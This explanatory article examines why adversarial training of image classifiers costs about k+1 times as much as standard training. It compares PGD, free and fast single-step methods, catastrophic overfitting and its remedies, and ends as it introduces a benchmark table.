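# The compute overhead of adversarial training relative to standard training

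## Why training against k attack steps costs about k+1 times as much

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed, within a stated limit, so that a model gets them wrong. For example, slightly shifting every pixel in a photograph of a horse can make an otherwise accurate classifier label it a dog. Because the model's weights change during training, adversarial training repeatedly generates new examples against the current weights. Generating them takes computation that standard training does not need, often several times as much as the training itself.

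Researchers call the limit on the change the perturbation budget and write it ε (epsilon). For images it is usually the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel. Much of this research runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, where the customary budget is 8/255, or eight levels on a 256-level scale. Madry and colleagues gave the method its usual form in 2017, as a minimum over a maximum:

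$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, x an image, y the correct label, δ the change to the image and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Standard training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

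The inner maximum has no closed-form solution, so practitioners approximate it by following gradients. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It takes a single step of full size, up or down in each pixel according to the sign of the gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

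Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result back into the budget (the Π below) whenever it strays outside. It repeats this update k times, usually from a random starting point:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

More steps make a stronger attack. Networks trained on plain FGSM examples resisted single-step attacks but failed against PGD, a multi-step attack, so training with 7 or 10 steps became common. Later variants of single-step training do better against PGD.

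### Counting passes

Each gradient in these formulas takes one forward and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the input through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass uses the chain rule to compute the gradients of that loss, working back through the layers. A standard training update takes one such pair of passes, while a PGD-k update takes k pairs to build the adversarial example and one more to adjust the weights on it. Each PGD-k update therefore takes k+1 times as much compute as a standard update of the same model. The multiple is 2 for FGSM, 8 for PGD-7 and 11 for PGD-10.

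*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the overhead as "roughly K+1 times more computation", because computing a gradient for the image takes about as much work as computing one for the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same count. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) instead says that adversarial training with N steps is typically N times slower, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) says "roughly K times". *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) uses both counts, giving 20 times for 20-step PGD (k) and 2 times for one-step FGSM (k+1). The two counts differ little at 20 steps, but at one step "k times" would mean that FGSM training takes no more computation than standard training,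 whereas Wong and colleagues themselves count one FGSM epoch (one pass through the training data) as equal to two standard epochs.

### Counting arithmetic

The k+1 rule assumes that a backward pass takes as much compute in the attack as in training, but it can take less. At every layer, a backward pass in training carries the gradient back towards the input and also calculates the gradient for that layer's weights. An attack changes only the image, so it doesn't need the weight gradients.

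Bu notes that the forward pass and these two calculations each take about the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of arithmetic that does not depend on hardware. Call that amount one unit. A standard update then costs three units, an attack step that skips the weight gradients costs two, and a full PGD-k update costs 2k + 3. Dividing by three gives the multiple:

$$\frac{2k+3}{3} = 1 + \frac{2k}{3}$$

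This comes to 1.7 for FGSM, 5.7 for k = 7 and 7.7 for k = 10. These figures come from operation counts and hold only if the code skips the weight gradients, which much of the code in 2022 did not. Bu timed a 50-step PGD attack on a ResNet-50 (a common image classifier) in six widely used attack libraries, then added one line that switched off the weight gradients before the forward pass. The attacks ran 1.36 to 1.48 times faster, close to the theoretical 1.5. Adversarial training with the unmodified libraries therefore took nearly k+1 times as long as standard training.

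The formula also does not hold when most of the weights are frozen, as in many fine-tuning methods. The standard update then skips nearly all weight gradients too and costs about two units, so the multiple is (2k + 2)/2, which is k+1 again. The multiple can exceed k+1 when the update needs a shorter backward pass than the attack. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), the update's backward pass runs only from the loss to a small trainable intervention inside the model, while an attack on the input would need a backward pass through the whole model.

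The choice of loss can also add compute. Many of the strongest image models use TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this recipe with a FLOP counter and broke the total down into forward-pass equivalents. Ten attack steps take 20, and computing the clean outputs that the attack compares against takes 1. The update takes 6, because its forward and backward passes both handle two versions of each image. The total is 27, which is 9 times the 3 needed for a standard update. Plain PGD-10 would take 7.7 times as much as a standard update.

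### Measured times

Measured training times don't match either formula exactly. Shafahi and colleagues report times for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, ran standard and PGD-10 training for 155 epochs each on the same two GPUs with the same hyperparameters, so theirs is the cleanest comparison. Zhan, Wang and Xiong, in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, quote an older pair of timings for a somewhat larger network. Johnson and Rim timed single epochs of a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

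| Run | k | Standard | Adversarial | Measured multiple | k+1 | 1 + 2k/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, Gupta and colleagues | 10 | 1.1 h | 6.8 h | 6.2 | 11 | 7.7 |
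| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10, Gupta and colleagues | 10 | 2.2 h | 14.7 h | 6.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, quoted by Zhan and colleagues | 10 | 3.88 h | 45.22 h | 11.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
| MNIST, one epoch, Johnson and Rim | 10 | 5.4 s (fitted) | 32.3 s | 6.0 | 11 | 7.7 |

The three ratios from Shafahi and colleagues fall between the two formulas. Those from Gupta and colleagues fall below both, which could not happen if only arithmetic took time. A standard update probably includes work that attack steps do not repeat, such as loading the images and applying the optimiser. The MNIST timings fit this explanation. Johnson and Rim found that an epoch with K attack steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each step added roughly half the time of a standard epoch, rather than the two-thirds expected from the FLOP count. The older pair of timings is slightly above k+1. For ten steps,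 measured multiples range from 6 to nearly 12, so timing a few hundred batches on the machine in question gives a better estimate than either formula.

Idle hardware also makes FLOPs a worse predictor of running time. A GPU spends part of each call launching operations, allocating memory and synchronising, and this overhead stays about the same however little data the call contains. Zhan and colleagues measured how much data a 10-step attack can process at once before its running time starts to rise. For a ResNet-18 on four RTX 6000 Ada cards, the limit was six minibatches of 128 images, so attacking one minibatch took about as long as attacking six. For a WideResNet-34-10 on a single RTX 4090, the limit was an eighth of a minibatch. In the first setting, attacking only half the images in each batch would halve the attack's FLOPs but save almost no time. Generating attacks for several minibatches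 in one call made one existing method 3.45 times faster on CIFAR-10. Large models keep their hardware busy, so FLOPs predict their running time better.

The most quoted multiples come from early work on ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes) and look like applications of the rule. Shafahi and colleagues put the 10-step training of Kannan and colleagues at 11 times the compute of standard training, and the 30-step training in Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, at 31 times, both exactly k+1. The first run used 53 GPUs and the second 128, which at the time put such training beyond most laboratories. Xie and colleagues reached 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step attack, where the previous best was 27.9%, and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack.

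### The price of a given level of robustness

The k+1 multiple applies to each update, so the total compute also depends on how many updates a robust model needs and how large it has to be. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a whole run with T attack steps takes "at least" T+1 times as much compute as standard training. But a run can take less if it doesn't use the attack throughout. Gupta and colleagues noticed that a finished robust model treats adversarial examples from its own early epochs much like ordinary images. They therefore trained on ordinary images first and switched to PGD later, which cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with comparable accuracy.

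The desired level of robustness matters far more. Researchers usually measure it by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, usually AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists a single-step method that reaches 48.64% after about half an hour of training. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reaches 73.71%, but took more than 10^21 FLOPs to train.

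Two groups have tried to measure how robust accuracy rises with training compute. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps (1 to 10), the length of training and whether to add a million synthetic images. They sorted the runs into 19 bins by training FLOPs, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted a power law, which had an exponent of 0.01. Taken literally, that means ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%.

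That exponent is a better description of their recipes than of any general limit. Their best model reached 60.14% when others had already published 71%, and their attempt to reproduce a published result of 63.58% reached only 59.92%. They also used a single small dataset and had no confidence intervals. Their results suggest that synthetic images could help, since accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs that used them.

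In more than 230 runs, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of seven quality levels. They fitted the loss as a sum of three terms: one that shrinks as the network grows, one that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a floor that depends on image quality. With good images, the best use of extra compute was to enlarge the network and dataset at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used networks too big for their data. A 79-million-weight network trained on more images beat the previous best, which had 267 million weights, by about a point with the same training compute. Their largest run used 500 million images and reached 73.71%.

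They approximate the compute for a run as 7,822 FLOPs per weight per training image. The usual figure for language models is 6 per weight per token (a word or piece of one), and adversarial training explains only a small part of the difference. Dividing 7,822 by the 27 forward passes counted earlier gives about 290 FLOPs per weight for one forward pass. That agrees with Debenedetti and colleagues, who give 10.5 billion FLOPs for a network of 36 million weights. An image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, which accounts for a factor of about 145. The attack and the TRADES loss account for the remaining factor of 9.

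The fits, when extrapolated, level off near 90% robust accuracy, which is also about where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans plateau. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class GPUs. Three members of the team reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and the group judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had erased the original object or turned it into something else. The exact compute figure deserves little weight, because three reviewers are a small sample and 10^30 FLOPs is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond any run used in the fit. It still seems safe to conclude that adding compute alone is not a feasible way to reach 90%, at least with the methods of 2024.

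Work from 2026 has reduced the compute needed without changing that outlook much. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it with an edge-preserving filter, both in training and in use. Combined with adversarial training, this reached 74.32% under AutoAttack with about 35% of the training FLOPs of the 73.71% model. Their models needed between 15% and 50% of the compute of competing methods for equal accuracy. However, noise can interfere with an attack, and the score was 73.00% under the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness. Accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 90.12% against 93.68%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that some of the gain against larger perturbations comes from gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attack relies on without fixing the underlying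 weakness. Under an attack they designed to get around the filter, there was still an improvement, but it was smaller at those larger perturbations.

The saving also shrinks with scale. In their fits, each tenfold increase in compute buys 3.25 points of robust accuracy with the filter and 4.21 points for earlier methods without it, so the two lines converge. (The 4.21 is itself three times what the 2023 power law implies at 60%, a fair measure of how much better data and better-chosen model sizes have helped.)

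Johnson and Rim replace the attack loop with a penalty. Their method uses the forward pass to find the directions in which a network is most sensitive, then penalises its response along them, which takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST it matches 40-step training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's overall magnitude. But perturbations of that size do little damage even to an undefended network, which still scores 99.10%, against 99.20% for theirs. At 15%, the undefended network scores 17.54%, their method 60.33% and 40-step training 76.03%.

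## Two ways to cut the cost: reusing gradients and taking a single attack step

Most of the k+1 multiple comes from the attack, so researchers have tried to compute attack gradients more efficiently or use fewer of them. Free adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) gets its attack gradients from backward passes that training performs anyway. The fast adversarial training of Wong and colleagues takes a single attack step per update. Both groups reported training robust models with about as much compute as standard training. The best-known speed-up, from 83 hours to 6 minutes, comes mostly from other changes made at the same time.

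### Free adversarial training

In standard training, the backward pass already carries the gradient back to the network's first layer. Extending it one step further, to the image, also yields the gradient that an attack needs. Free training uses both gradients:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a minibatch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
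3. Move δ by a full-sized FGSM step with the image gradient, and clip it to the perturbation budget.
4. Repeat on the same minibatch for a total of m passes, then go on to the next one, keeping δ as its starting point.

Each backward pass provides only one attack step, so the method trains on each minibatch m times in a row to strengthen the attack, which is called minibatch replay. With m = 8, the method has taken seven attack steps on the current images by the last replay, as in PGD-7, except that the weights have changed between steps. The first replay uses a perturbation made for other images, which is probably a poor attack on the current ones.

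Replay does not save compute by itself, because eight replays take eight pairs of forward and backward passes, as many as one PGD-7 update. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports the same number of backward passes for both methods. But the eight replays produce eight weight updates instead of one. Shafahi and colleagues therefore divide the number of epochs by the number of replays, m, which keeps the total number of updates, and so nearly all the compute, the same as in standard training.

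Replay gives the model less varied data from one update to the next. Each image is still used in the same number of updates, but in bursts of m, so a 205-epoch run with m = 8 goes through the data only about 26 times. The network might overfit to each batch or forget earlier ones. To measure the effect, Shafahi and colleagues trained with replay on ordinary images, without any attack. Accuracy fell slightly at small m and sharply at large m, though at m = 16 it was still higher than the clean accuracy of a PGD-7 model.

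Their CIFAR-10 results with the attack included were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 min |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 min |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 min |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 min |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |

With m = 8, free training took five minutes longer than standard training and was slightly more robust than PGD-7 training, which took almost seven times as long. On CIFAR-100, free training was more robust than PGD-7 training by about three points.

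Free training did less well on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, PGD-2 training of a ResNet-50 took 3.46 times as long as free training with m = 4, but its accuracy was about 4.5 points higher under a 100-step attack (36.3% against 31.8%) and 4 points higher on clean images. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, narrowed the robustness gap to less than half a point. This took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, which is still about 30% less time than the PGD-2 run, but the larger network needs more compute for every prediction. At a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy peaked at 43.4% with m = 4 replays and fell to 40.0% with m = 8.

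Free training has also looked weaker on CIFAR-10 under stronger tests. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran AutoAttack on the published models. The PGD-trained model of Madry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy, the fast model 43.21% and the free model 41.47%. When the *FastAT Benchmark* retrained all the methods on the same network, free training tied with plain PGD training at 44.3% but was six points behind PGD training with weight averaging.

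Free training may have an advantage in long runs, where PGD-trained networks tend to memorise their training images. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. After PGD-10 training, robust accuracy was 95.1% on the training images but 43.7% on the test images. After free training with m = 8, it was 55.6% on the training images and 48.2% on the test images. Cheng and colleagues derive bounds which suggest that updating the weights and the perturbation together narrows this gap. But shorter PGD training may work better. Wong and colleagues trained a similar network with PGD-7 for 40 epochs and reached 50.7%, against 46.2% for a 96-epoch run of free training.

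### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues asked why free training works at all. It takes the same full-sized steps as FGSM training, yet its models resist PGD and those from plain FGSM training do not. They noticed that free training starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous minibatch. Since that perturbation has little to do with the new images, they guessed that any non-zero start would serve, and replaced it with a random one. Their method draws a random shift η within the budget, takes one FGSM step from there, clips the result and updates the weights:

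$$\eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\eta + 1.25\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y))\big)$$

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, training for 30 epochs and measuring robust accuracy with a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times. FGSM training that started from a zero perturbation ended with 0% robust accuracy. Starting from the leftover perturbation gave 42.4%, and a random start gave 44.0%. With a random start, lengthening the step from ε to 1.25ε raised accuracy to 46.1%, but a step of 2ε reduced it to 0%. Both 0% results are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robust accuracy that single-step training is prone to.

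The random start seems to help because it makes the average perturbation smaller, which is a simpler explanation than Wong and colleagues' proposal that it makes the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the random start reduces the average perturbation to about the size of a plain FGSM step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a 7/255 step reached 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random start. Neither the random start nor the smaller step adds any passes through the network.

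With its one attack step, fast training costs twice as much per update as standard or free training, so it can only beat free training by needing fewer updates. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same network, graphics card and training techniques for all three:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Cost in standard epochs (k+1 rule) | Total time |
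|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.94 | 80 | 17.5 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.4 min |
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25.36 | 30 | 6.3 min |

(An epoch of free training here has as many updates as a standard epoch, so 80 epochs are ten passes through the data.)

The times per epoch are in the ratio 8.0 to 1 to 1.9, almost exactly what the k+1 rule predicts. Multiplying them by the number of epochs gives the total times. Free training went through the data as often as PGD-7 training and made eight times as many weight updates, but took just as long to reach 45%. Its sevenfold speed advantage over PGD-7 had disappeared because of the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the weight updates. Wong and colleagues used a cyclic schedule, in which the rate rises steadily and then falls. It cut PGD-7 training from 205 epochs to 10, but free training only from 205 to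 80. Free training also became unstable at high learning rates, so its maximum rate was 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the other two methods.

Choosing 45% as the target favours the single-step method. Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD-7 run reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while their best 30-epoch FGSM run reached only 46.1% in 12 minutes.

### Where the speed-up came from

Wong and colleagues set their 6 minutes against 4,966 minutes for the original PGD-7 code of Madry and colleagues, a 783-fold difference. Their timings allow it to be split into three factors:

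| Change | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs of PGD-7 | 205 epochs | 10 epochs | 20.5 |
| Faster epochs of PGD-7 | 1,456 s | 105 s | 13.9 |
| Random-start FGSM instead of PGD-7 | 17.5 min | 6.3 min | 2.8 |
| All three | 4,966 min | 6.3 min | 783 |

The faster attack therefore accounts for a factor of 2.8 in the speedup. Each epoch ran 4.1 times faster than with PGD-7, but training needed 1.5 times as many epochs. The other two changes made PGD-7 training 284 times faster without changing the number of attack steps.

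The cyclic schedule accounts for most of the fall in epochs, though the old run also used a different network and wasn't set to stop at 45%. Each epoch is faster mainly because the network is smaller and because mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Wong and colleagues don't separate these two effects on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, mixed precision cut the time for free training by only about a quarter, so the network probably matters more. They ran the old code on their own hardware, so the speedup doesn't come from a faster graphics card.

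The ImageNet comparison also combines the effects of several changes. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, fast training took 12.1 hours and free training took 52.2 hours, both on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, and both reached about 43% robust accuracy. But fast training used mixed precision, while free training used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With mixed precision, free training takes 38.8 hours, which makes fast training 3.2 times as fast instead of 4.3. The fast run also used the cyclic schedule and trained on smaller images at first. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than free training's at this budget, and 5 points lower at 4/255.

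Wong and colleagues also ran free training on ImageNet with the same techniques and the same amount of compute as fast training. At 4/255, free training reached 27.8% and fast training, the single-step method, reached 30.2%, a lead of only 2.4 points. This is the closest to a like-for-like test on ImageNet, but they had not tuned the settings for free training, and they warn against concluding that it is incompatible with these techniques.

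A third way to save time is to carry perturbations over from one epoch to the next. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, store each image's perturbation and add one more attack step in the next epoch. Because training crops and flips images at random, they also have to realign the stored perturbations. The method reached 51.0% accuracy under PGD-20 in 134 minutes, while PGD-10 training took 15 times as long (2,027 minutes) and reached 47.1%. However, ordinary training with a single attack step took 435 minutes in the same comparison, with the same number of passes per update, so a factor of about 3.2 in the speedup probably comes from a shorter training schedule. Reusing perturbations did make the single step far more effective, since one-step training without them reached only 22.3%.

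### Is robust training as cheap as standard training?

Shafahi and colleagues describe the overhead of free training as negligible, and Wong and colleagues call fast training "no more costly than standard training in practice". Both claims depend on which standard training run is used as the baseline.

Free training's 785 minutes match the time of a standard run with the same number of updates, but a standard model may not need that many. Zheng and colleagues timed standard training on CIFAR-10 at 55 minutes and free training at 640 minutes on the same type of card, nearly 12 times as long. Their PGD-10 run took 37 times as long as standard training, far more than the factor of 11 given by the k+1 rule. The weight updates alone took 214 minutes of that run, almost four times as long as the entire standard run. The attack made each update take roughly nine times as long, and the longer schedule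 accounts for the rest of the increase.

Fast training still takes close to twice as long as standard training when both use the same number of epochs and the same engineering. Its six minutes is similar to the time of quick standard runs in DAWNBench, a competition for training speed, but the techniques that made it quick came from standard training. A free-training epoch takes about as long as a standard one, so 15 standard epochs on the hardware of Wong and colleagues would take roughly 3.3 minutes, compared with six for their robust run.

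*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies random-start FGSM to world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, and likewise estimates that this takes twice as many backward passes as ordinary training. Two or three PGD steps took more compute and brought no consistent improvement. Free training is also still used, for example to produce the robust image models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

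Some newer methods combine the two ideas. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) takes a single attack step, then extends the backward pass of the weight update to the image, as free training does. Free training uses the resulting gradient to attack the same images again, but SORA compares it with the gradient from the attack step to measure how sharply the loss surface bends, and adjusts the step size for the next batch accordingly. This takes almost no more compute than FGSM training, but each update still needs two pairs of passes.

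## Catastrophic overfitting and the cost of preventing it

Single-step training takes about twice as much compute as standard training, but its saving over multi-step training is worthless if the model isn't robust. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD falls to about zero within an epoch or so, while clean accuracy stays high. In one CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so the problem wasn't visible in the training loss. Long PGD runs can also lose robust accuracy, but gradually and only on test images, whereas catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images too.

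Small changes to the attack can determine whether a run collapses. In tests by Wong and colleagues, either starting the perturbation at zero or using a step size of 2ε reduced robust accuracy to 0%, though both models kept 85% to 86% clean accuracy. With a random start and a perturbation budget of 8/255, step sizes above 11/255 led to collapse.

Their remedy was early stopping. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one training minibatch with 5-step PGD and stopped the run if accuracy had suddenly dropped. This adds less than 1% to the compute, since an epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 takes nearly 800 pairs of forward and backward passes. But stopping early leaves the model undertrained. The zero-start run ended with 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy, compared with 44.0% and 85.3% for the full random-start run. The check also needs a strong enough attack. Pan (2026), in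 *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during a collapse that 10-step PGD clearly exposed.

### Why a single step stops working

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the loss is linear within the budget. The gradient is then the same everywhere, so moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its sign raises the loss as much as possible. If the loss surface bends, the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss a full step away. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

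$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both places. In their run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. Until then the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so one step had been nearly as good as many. They also produced a collapse in a network with only four filters and traced it to one of them. That filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such a filter in deep networks.

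A linear approximation is more accurate over short distances, which would explain why the shorter perturbations from a random start help. For a step of size α, they calculate the root-mean-square change per pixel as:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

With a random start and the recommended step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.89ε. With a step of 2ε it is exactly ε, the same as for FGSM with a zero start, and both runs collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether a random start helps by adding variety. They reduced the variety in PGD training by forcing every pixel to change by exactly ε, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety doesn't seem to matter much.

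A random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. At 16/255, free training also collapsed. PGD-2 training averaged 9.9% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of its five runs failed, while PGD-10 training reached 33.2%.

The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well. Zero-start FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting at perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, but random-start training overfitted catastrophically at 6/255, even though its perturbations are shorter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the compute to repeat these runs with several random seeds, so the random-start failure may be due to chance.

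### Recovery and delay

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) proposed that a random start mainly helps training recover from catastrophic overfitting. They measured robust accuracy every 10 batches instead of once per epoch, and saw that even an apparently healthy run had collapsed and recovered within a few batches. They suggest that a random start sometimes lets the attack find a useful direction again. To test this, they trained with a zero start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The model collapsed several times but recovered each time.

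This shows that recovery is enough to keep a run from failing, but random starts may also work in other ways. In the same experiments, adding a random start made collapses much rarer, as the shorter-perturbation account predicts. The two accounts are compatible because one concerns why the attack fails and the other concerns what happens afterwards.

In longer runs, a random start only delays the collapse. Li and colleagues trained 25 random-start runs for 100 epochs, and all of them collapsed by epoch 70. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports collapse at epoch 20 with a zero start and at epoch 74 with a random start. The original fast method therefore works partly because it stops after 15 or 30 epochs.

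Pan suggests that a collapsed run often stays collapsed because the training loss barely changes between robust and collapsed weights, so its gradient does little to push the weights back. Pan saved the weights of a zero-start run every 100 batches, together with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. When Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared.

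### What the remedies cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevent collapse with GradAlign, a penalty on low gradient alignment. The penalty contains gradients, so training has to differentiate twice and takes about three times as long as FGSM training. By the k+1 rule, that is about six times the compute of standard training, the same as PGD-5. At 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.6% robust accuracy, while PGD-2 reached 48.4% with half the compute. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where it reached 28.9% and PGD-2 was unreliable.

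Adding stronger noise takes almost no extra compute. N-FGSM, introduced in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), changes each pixel by a random amount of up to 2ε, takes a full FGSM step from there and leaves out the clipping. It needs no more passes than ordinary FGSM training. It matched or beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs with a third of the compute.

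N-FGSM is also evidence against the idea that keeping perturbations short prevents collapse. Its root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε per pixel if the noise and the gradient sign are independent, compared with 0.89ε for the random-start method. But de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed as smooth with N-FGSM as with GradAlign, so the broader point about linearity still holds.

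A method that saves compute on each run can lose that advantage if it needs new settings for every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, using the best settings from earlier work. N-FGSM had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their SORA method had 35.5%. They tried to find better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the usual datasets. Such searches can cancel the compute savings, because six FGSM runs take slightly more compute than one PGD-10 run of the same length.

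SORA varies the step size because a collapsed model may resist only perturbations of particular sizes. One such model had high accuracy against FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed against steps of 2/255. SORA therefore draws a random step for each pixel, in addition to adjusting the maximum step. On CIFAR-10 it used the largest allowed step for almost all of training, so adjusting the maximum matters mainly on harder data. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM.

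Another option is to use PGD only when it is needed. Li and colleagues checked for collapse every 20 batches and repaired the model with 20 batches of PGD-10 training. This allowed longer training, and the model reached 48.4% in 28 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for the original fast method and 51.7% in 166 minutes for PGD. When they switched permanently to PGD near the end, the model reached 53.1% in 41 minutes, a quarter of the time full PGD training took. That run also used a smaller budget in the single-step phase, but the same change improved PGD training by only 0.4 points.

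Jia and colleagues instead start each attack from stored perturbations, which uses extra memory rather than extra gradient passes. The *FastAT Benchmark* reports that this method takes 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs), compared with 4.6 GB for ordinary FGSM training.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of one of the methods, and they use different networks and schedules. The *FastAT Benchmark*, released in April 2026, implements 21 methods in one codebase. Each method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a similar network on Tiny-ImageNet for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table gives training times and AutoAttack accuracies for seven of the methods, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations.

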